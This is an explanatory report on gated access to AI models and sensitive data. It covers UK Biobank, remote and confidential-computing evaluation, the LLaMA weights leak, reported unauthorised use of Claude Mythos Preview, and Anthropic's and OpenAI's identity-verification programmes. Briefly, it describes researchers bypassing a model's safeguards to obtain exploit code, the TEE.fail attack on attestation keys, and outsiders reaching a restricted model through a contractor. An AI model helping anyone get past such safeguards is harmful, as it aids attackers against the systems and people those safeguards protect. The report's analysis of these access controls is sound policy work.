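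Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It therefore plans an automated system that uses AI to separate results from participants' data. It has given several dates for the system, from the end of 2026 to mid-2027.

Honest users have had to wait for access. UK Biobank first told them to expect it again in early May. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), its chief executive, Collins, later announced a phased return from September, at first without any downloads of results and then with limited manual checking. On 22 October he said that an outside security firm had found the platform secure but that government and health data bodies had yet to approve its return, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By then the platform had been closed for six months. The University of Manchester's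 *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December meeting about the staged reopening.

None of this recovers the copies downloaded before the 2024 change, when UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended. UK Biobank's contract lets it audit institutions, and it now refuses to restore an institution's access until the institution confirms its deletions. That gives the institution a reason to confirm, but the confirmation may be as unreliable as Cambridge Analytica's was.

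### Studying a model's internals remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, applies the same idea to AI models. The US National Science Foundation gave it $9 million in funding. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and the software sends it to a server that already has the model loaded. The server runs the experiment and returns the values the researcher asked for.

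To find where a model stores the fact that Paris is in France, a researcher might record the activity of one layer while the model reads a sentence about Paris, insert that activity while it reads a sentence about Rome, and see whether the answer changes from Italy to France. Repeating this layer by layer shows which parts of the model carry the information. Researchers can't do this with black-box access, which only lets them see the model's answers.

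NDIF has offered this kind of access to models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes each, that model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Few university groups have that much hardware, but many can share one loaded copy. Researchers have to wait their turn and send data over a network, but they don't spend time loading the model themselves.

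NDIF was built for models with public weights, so it doesn't need to hide them from its users. A researcher who doubts a result and has enough hardware can repeat the experiment elsewhere. A company that keeps its model secret would have to limit which internal values leave the server, and outsiders would have to trust that it had loaded the right model. NDIF therefore shows that remote research on model internals is practical, but it has not tested whether such access can keep weights secret.

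### Testing a model when both sides have secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has worked on cases where outsiders cannot see a company's data. Beers and Toner (2025) describe two of its pilots in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The first was part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. Outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a video site.

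The procedure resembles OpenSAFELY's. Researchers write code against mock data, the company reviews it, and approved code runs on the real data. The main burden is the time people spend reviewing requests. But the company both holds the data and decides which questions researchers may ask about it. Meta has somewhat less control over research with its Content Library, because an outside archive reviews the applicants. Researchers also have to trust that the company has connected the data its service actually uses.

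The second pilot involved Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In such a test, the institute has reason to keep its questions private, because the developer could train the model to answer them and some may themselves be sensitive. The developer, in turn, doesn't want to give the institute a copy of the model's weights. OpenMined arranged for the test to run in a hardware-protected environment that would release only results both sides had agreed to.

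The pilot used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins. This demonstrated the procedure without putting real secrets at risk, but it could not show what the procedure would cost with a frontier model or whether either side would trust it with their most sensitive material.

Such environments depend on processors that encrypt their memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Before either side sends anything, the processor produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, a step called attestation. Each side compares the statement with the program it has inspected and releases its decryption key only if they match.

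Confidential computing can protect a model with little slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models running on Nvidia chips with the protection on and off. For most typical queries, the protection reduced performance by less than 7%, and with larger models and longer texts the reduction was almost zero. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the AI chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model and produced results that a third party could verify.

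Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker fake a protected environment. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so it matters most when one party to the test also hosts the machine. Attestation alone also can't show that the tested model is the one the developer offers to customers.

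### Protecting weights and protecting outputs

Health enclaves can check outputs because privacy risks usually have a recognisable form. UK Biobank tells researchers to round or suppress very small numbers, and to include at least 100 participants in each cell of an online browser of results. A checker can apply these rules without knowing whether the medical conclusion is right. Tables that are harmless separately can still reveal private information in combination, but the rules cover most of what a study needs to publish.

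The weights of a large model are also fairly easy to recognise because of their size. If a server could send out only one gigabyte a day, stealing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two years. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 to make its weights harder to steal. A determined user could still train an imitation on the model's answers, so such limits protect the weights better than they protect the model's capabilities.

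A limit on file size won't stop a dangerous answer, because instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, or code that breaks into a hospital's network, might be only a few kilobytes. A reviewer would need expert knowledge to recognise the danger, and might have to read thousands of answers. Blocking the file may also be too late, because a researcher who has read the instructions on screen can remember them or write them down. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by never showing researchers the raw records, but someone testing a model's answers often has to read them.

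AI has also made output checking harder for health data. A researcher may want to train a model inside an enclave and take it out as a research output. UK Biobank's committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' data from its training set. A checker who can spot small numbers in a table cannot find a patient's record by reading through the model's weights. The model would need its own tests before release, or would have to stay in the enclave.

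### Where an enclave is enough

An enclave suits research whose results are safe to publish, such as measuring a model's bias, finding which internal components handle a task, or searching its training data for copyrighted books. The developer keeps the weights, and a reviewer can check that the results contain averages rather than large extracts from the model or its data. A false statement of purpose does less damage in an enclave because the researcher can take out only the reviewed results.

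Secure enclaves suit tests of dangerous abilities only if the evaluators can work from a score alone. An institute could run secret questions on biological weapons and learn that a model answered 70% correctly, without anyone taking the answers out of the enclave. But a model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge, because it refused, or because the test software rejected a correct answer, and evaluators often need transcripts to tell which. One compromise is to let a few vetted people read the transcripts inside the enclave and release only their conclusions.

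When research aims to produce something hazardous, such as a way around a model's safeguards or a working cyberattack, an enclave protects only the weights. The developer still has to decide who may do the work, watch for misuse, and judge which findings are safe to publish. Recording researchers' conversations with the model helps the developer spot misuse, but it may expose confidential work. Cyber defenders pose a further difficulty because they need to take the model's answers out of the enclave and use them on real systems.

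## Two models meant for chosen users: LLaMA in 2023 and Claude Mythos in 2026

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers. Within about a week anyone could download them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to more than 50 organisations. Members of a private online forum reportedly began using it the same day. They never had the weights, so Anthropic could end their access once it knew about it, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA.

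### Who could have LLaMA

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers had the computing power to train or run large language models, which held back work on problems such as bias and false statements. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and Meta expected the smaller ones to be easier to retrain and test.

Meta licensed LLaMA for noncommercial research. It invited applications from academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories, and said it would decide case by case. It said these conditions were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But approved applicants received a full copy of the weights, so from then on Meta could rely only on the licence to limit how they used the model.

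### How the weights spread

*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that someone posted a link to the complete package on the anonymous message board 4chan a week after the announcement. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta could not stop the spread by getting one website shut down.

Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The developer shawwn gave a different account in *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge* (2023). The leaked files included a personal download link that Meta had issued, which suggests that the leaker was someone Meta had approved. If so, the approval process worked as designed and the leaker broke the licence afterwards. shawwn thought Meta could identify the person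 from its own records, but doing so would not have recovered the copies.

Meta tried to remove the weights. It disabled the exposed link within two hours of shawwn publicising it, but shawwn put another copy online the same night. On 20 March, more than two weeks after the weights became public, a firm acting for Meta sent a copyright complaint about shawwn's repository to GitHub, where programmers share code. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the firm alleged that most of the repository's copies infringed too, and GitHub applied the complaint to all 403 repositories in the network.

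### What people did with LLaMA

Stanford researchers built Alpaca, one of the best-known LLaMA projects, using weights they had under Meta's research licence rather than from the leak. They took the chatbot down soon after its release because of its false answers and rising costs.

The leak let many more people experiment. Early users had complained that LLaMA wrote poorly, but shawwn traced much of the problem to the default settings in Meta's code and got far better results by changing them. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that runs the models on an ordinary laptop. Other people used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations with matches.

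In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accepted that open access can help researchers find and fix a model's weaknesses, but said Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They also called LLaMA's protections "seemingly minimal". For example, it would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

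The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in its own restricted environment. A hosted version could have supported some of the same research, though Meta would probably have had to pay for the computing, and the designers of the National Deep Inference Fabric did not describe their hosted system until 2024.

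The senators wanted answers by 15 June, and Meta does not appear to have published any. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, a technology news site, but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version. That September, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended open models before another Senate committee. According to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), he argued that sharing them improves safety and widens access, though he did not think that every model "can or should be open".

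The senators feared fraud, spam and malware, but could point only to mild misuse of LLaMA. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that he did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was less capable than the largest commercial models. He also noted that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, so keeping LLaMA private would have made little difference.

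LLaMA's release would attract little attention today. Meta licensed its successor, Llama 2, for most commercial uses in July 2023 and released newer versions until April 2025. Other developers, many of them Chinese, now publish the weights of much stronger models without asking who wants them or why.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview and gave none of them the weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work.

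In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that Anthropic did not plan to release the preview to the public, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

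A well-known organisation's purpose is easier to judge than a lone applicant's, since Apple and the Linux Foundation plainly have software to protect. But the organisation then decides which of its employees use the model. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across the invited companies probably had access. He thought a leak was bound to happen.

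### The private forum

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private forum had been using the model. One of them reportedly had access to Anthropic's systems as a contractor, and information leaked from another AI company also helped them get in. If this account is right, the weakness lay with Anthropic's suppliers, not with the companies it had invited.

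Much of the story rests on what the group told Bloomberg:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used the model through a supplier's environment | Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of this |
| The access did not extend to Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic said it had no evidence that it did |
| The group got in on 7 April and went on using the model regularly | The group's account |
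| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| The group did not use the model for cyberattacks | The group's account |

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they cannot show everything the group had done with it in the previous two weeks. The Decoder reported that the users said they had kept to harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic could check that claim against its logs if they covered the supplier's environment.

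The early reports describe no harm. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard, meaning harm was plausible but had not occurred. Lindner thought that if a random forum could get access, China must already have done so, but he offered no other evidence.

Anthropic seems to have learned of the unauthorized access from outside the company, as Facebook did with Cambridge Analytica. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams said that if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, failing to detect unusual use would be "wildly irresponsible". Another expert, Summer Fowler, advised companies to give suppliers credentials that expire quickly and to log which model each person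 uses.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's restrictions left some defenders without access to Mythos Preview. Tech Brew (2026) contrasted the forum, whose unvetted members had gained access, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and had an obvious use for the model but reportedly did not have it.

### A ban on foreign nationals

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026). A week later it launched two versions of a newer model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had the preview.

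In a letter on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

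The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. However, a person's nationality is weak evidence of their purpose. Read literally, the order would have barred most staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. It might not have stopped the forum group, which relied on a contractor who already had access.

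The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

When Anthropic ran its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so no American order could recall it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the research.

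Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, with no zero-retention option, to investigate attempts to evade the safeguards. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

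The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed standard for how serious such a bypass has to be before a government should act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one that asks four questions:

- How much does the bypass add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work would an attacker need to use it?
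- How easily could someone discover it?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question, because weaker models could produce the same results.

### The government's list

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved it for a set of US organisations, presumably because officials could review a short list of users more easily than the general public. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 unnamed customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI complied but said this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default.

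Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary government review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not yet worked out the details.

The White House said it finalised the review framework on 1 August. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published by the non-profit Protect Democracy, that the White House has described the framework only in general terms. The group filed a freedom of information request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices to enforce the request.

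Companies were also unsure how to join the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives members the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

The government has a reason to keep the members' names secret, since attackers could use a public list to choose whose employees to target, but that reason does not apply to the membership criteria. Without published criteria, a company cannot tell what it would have to change to qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected it for poor security or for its politics. The European Union publishes its conditions for vetted researchers, so the team that applied for TikTok's data could at least see which ones it had not met.

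Anthropic has since widened access to its models. In October it began moving Glasswing's members into an expanded programme that other security professionals can apply to join.

### What each company could take back

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and had disabled both models for every customer by the next day. Meta got 403 repositories taken down in 2023, but this did not remove copies of LLaMA that people had already downloaded.

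However, a company can only withdraw access it knows about. The forum group had reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and still had access. Anthropic also could not take back the model's answers. If the group had asked the model to find software flaws, it could have exploited them until maintainers fixed them and users installed the updates.

The risk also grows with the number of trusted organisations, because each has its own employees and suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 99.5% chance of keeping its access secure for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all stay secure is about 78% for 50 organisations (0.995^50) and about 37% for 200, roughly the number with access after the June expansion. This calculation excludes the risk from Anthropic's own suppliers, where the reported breach began.

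A shorter list would be easier to protect, but fewer organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers did. Anthropic could instead limit what each account can do and watch more closely for unusual use. This would reduce the damage from a leak without excluding more defenders.

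## Identity checks for security work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI relax their models' safeguards for security professionals who pass a know-your-customer (KYC) identity check. Anthropic's scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026. OpenAI's is called Daybreak. Both companies can confirm an applicant's identity and much of their professional record, but they take the applicant's word for most of what happens after approval. Neither company's programme pages give figures for approvals, refusals or abuse by verified users.

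According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cybersecurity work to limit what attackers can do with them. Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the strongest tools.

### What an identity check establishes

Both companies use the verification firm Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone that can take a live selfie. The selfie makes it harder to apply with someone else's passport. Anyone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number.

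According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks an individual applicant's government ID and other signals, such as the health of their device. For later logins, it requires a hardware key, a small device that stores the login credential, so a thief who learns the password still can't get in. Neither measure stops a verified user from logging in and letting a colleague take over.

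An identity check may deter misuse, because the company can link the account to a real person and may have to name that person to the police. But Aleksandr Kogan and Bryan Pesta would both have passed such a check, because they used their real names and worked at real universities.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team does similar work while imitating a real attacker. Both may need exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides security work into three tiers according to how dangerous it could be:

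| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
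| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of the team's or firm's record | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

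All three tiers include Anthropic's newest models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2. They differ in which requests the safeguards let through.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE (the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recognised testing accreditation.

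A company's in-house red team has to show more, including proof of the company's wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for at least a year. The team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply testers' certificates, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except for proof of the wider programme. For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in the review.

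Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last rule catches only people who admit what they are doing.

Anthropic also sets rules for account security, because a stolen account would give an unverified person the same access. Programs often log in with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. Users with Defense Access must currently replace these keys at least every seven days and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, and Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which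 gives programs short-lived credentials instead.

Organisations with Red Team Access need phishing-resistant authentication. They must also attest that they control their testers' devices, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires a single company-wide login system and malware protection on every device.

### A bug hunter and a small firm

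Suppose an independent bug hunter earns a living from the bounties that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. She applies to Anthropic as an individual from a paid account, shows her passport, takes a selfie, describes her work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to reply in two days.

With Defense Access she can use Claude to analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real, but she can't use it to develop exploits. That requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. This could cost her money, because companies often want to see that a flaw is exploitable before they pay for it. She could found a company, but it would have to meet the conditions for a testing firm.

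Now suppose a firm with four testers has traded for three years but has no CVE credit, accreditation or other recognised proof. Anthropic has a separate route for small firms like this one. The firm must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

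The firm applies for Red Team Access and, if it qualifies, receives Defense Access while it waits. Approval covers only work on its own systems, so it needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients. It registers its testing as a managed service, in which its own staff use the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on this second request in about a week. Even if Anthropic met its targets for both decisions, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could do paid work with Red Team Access.

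If only one of the four testers had a certificate, the firm would not qualify through this route. It could reapply after seven days with better evidence, but a second tester might need months to prepare for the exam.

### Which answers Anthropic can check

Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the body that issued a certificate. It warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But several of its requirements have no outside record:

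| Requirement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Applicant's identity | Government ID, checked through Persona |
| Existence and age of the business | Business registration |
| CVE credits, memberships, accreditations and certificates | Public registries and issuers' directories |
| Recent client work | A document from the applicant, which a client could confirm |
| Planned use of Claude | The applicant's description |
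| Owner's permission for each test | The applicant's confirmation |
| Background checks and secure devices | The applicant's attestation |
| Number of users and the ban on long-lived keys | Limits that Anthropic can enforce in its own software |

The evidence is strongest on the applicant's past and weakest on permission from the owner of the system being tested, which is often all that separates a penetration test from a crime. In-house and government teams confirm at the start that they will get permission for every test, but Anthropic's published procedure does not require them to send Anthropic the permission each time.

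Anthropic also knows less about the other users than about the person who applied. A firm with Red Team Access can add members of the team it named, up to its limit of 75 people, without a new application. The instructions require identity documents only from the applicant. Under Defense Access, a company on Anthropic's Team plan automatically gives access to all its users. Any vetting of most users is therefore left to their employer.

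Anthropic partly compensates by keeping records of verified users' activity, with some exemptions, so that it can investigate misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber, now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as malware analysis and checking that patches work, and individuals may apply. Daybreak Red covers authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception.

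The tier also affects which models a user can get with fewer refusals. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where relaxing them requires Red. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. The bug hunter would therefore get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's newest models but not on OpenAI's.

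The small testing firm would also face different rules. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but bars them from using Daybreak in services for customers. It directs companies that want to offer such services to a separate partner programme. The firm would have to ask OpenAI which rule applied to its reports for clients.

OpenAI has stricter login rules for individuals than Anthropic. Individual users need a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. The key's credential must be impossible to copy to another device, and OpenAI must be able to verify the key's model during registration. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than Biometric Update reported. Someone who loses every key and recovery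 code may permanently lose the account, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the security settings.

OpenAI reviews applications for identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A newcomer with no public record would struggle to show that ability. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also refuses anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

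Applicants who fail verification may get another attempt, but support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for dishonest applicants to work out what to change, but also for honest applicants to correct a mistake.

OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from some individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked the users to apply again, without promising to restore their access. It has not said how many accounts this affected or whether the fault had let unqualified people in.

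### Verification for biology

Passing a cybersecurity check does not relax a model's safeguards for biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public model passes questions about life sciences research to Anthropic's Opus models. Scientists in the programme can instead ask Claude Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed for professional research. When Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can use the newer model through the company's verification programmes.

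OpenAI has published more about what it expects from biologists. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for access to its ordinary models for biology. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to represent the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI could use the last condition to question a marketing agency that wanted help with viruses, but would learn little from it about a virology institute.

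The rest of the application relies heavily on the organisation's promises. OpenAI's terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and a false or outdated answer is a material breach of contract. It must also cover other people's claims against OpenAI if someone breaks the terms while using its access, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to agree to this.

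That last term gives employers a financial reason to supervise their staff, which a signature alone may not provide. Under such terms, Cleveland State University might have had to pay because it kept certifying Pesta's compliance after the complaint against him.

OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, in two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Rosalind Discovery as suitable for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments. Discovery is monitored more strictly than Rosalind Research, which is for frontier biology and requires a separate review. Laboratories at US universities have their own application route. Other institutions need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI before they can request access.

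### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them intend misuse. The check stops 60% of those 20, but it also wrongly refuses 5% of the 9,980 honest applicants:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intend misuse | 8 | 12 |
| Honest | 9,481 | 499 |
| Total | 9,489 | 511 |

The check reduces the share of people who intend misuse from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 1,200 approved users, but it also rejects about 42 honest applicants for every dishonest one.

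Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one user can do. Suppose access is worth $2,000 to each honest user. The table gives the total benefit to honest users, minus the harm, under three policies:

| Harm by each misuser | Admit everyone | Use the check | Admit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | +$19.8 million | +$18.9 million | 0 |
| $500,000 | +$10.0 million | +$15.0 million | 0 |
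| $10 million | −$180 million | −$61 million | 0 |

The check is the best of the three policies when each misuser can do between about $83,000 and $2.4 million of harm. At $10,000, the check costs honest people more than it saves, so the company should admit everyone. At $10 million, it prevents $120 million of harm, but the eight misusers who get through do so much damage that the company would do better to admit nobody.

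A stricter check might not solve the problem. Suppose it stopped 90% of applicants who intend misuse but also refused 20% of honest ones. If the two malicious applicants who got through each caused $10 million of harm, there would still be a net loss of about $4 million, and the company would have turned away 1,996 honest people.

Limiting what each user can do could help more. If limits reduced the harm per misuser from $10 million to $1 million without making the model less useful to honest people, the original check would produce a net benefit of about $11 million. This favours tiers that reserve the most dangerous abilities for fewer people, and products that never let users prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, and describes tools that run the model in the background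 and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch.

The example also assumes that everyone applies once, but Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If the attempts were independent, about 16 of the 20 would get in within three attempts, and only about one honest person would still be refused. In practice the attempts would be related, because an honest person without a passport would fail every time and a dishonest one might learn which document to improve.

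### Who gets left out

Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but rejects expired cards, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. These rules make forgery harder, but they could exclude a refugee or someone waiting for a new passport. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can't make exceptions to its process.

Others lack the right employer, and neither company lets individuals apply for its more permissive cybersecurity tiers, however good their record. OpenAI offers biology access to organisations, so a biologist between jobs could not apply alone. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements, though OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. There is good reason to require an organisation, since it can supervise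 its staff and bear responsibility for them, but the requirement also favours people who already work for established institutions.

Access also depends on location. At first, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others. A university laboratory in Kenya or Germany can't use OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind. When the US directive against foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut down its models in June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

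Certificates are easier to check than skill, but the exams take money and time. Anthropic accepts other evidence from some applicants, including published research from in-house and government teams. A small firm with no other recognised proof needs two certified testers, even if its uncertified staff are better at the job.

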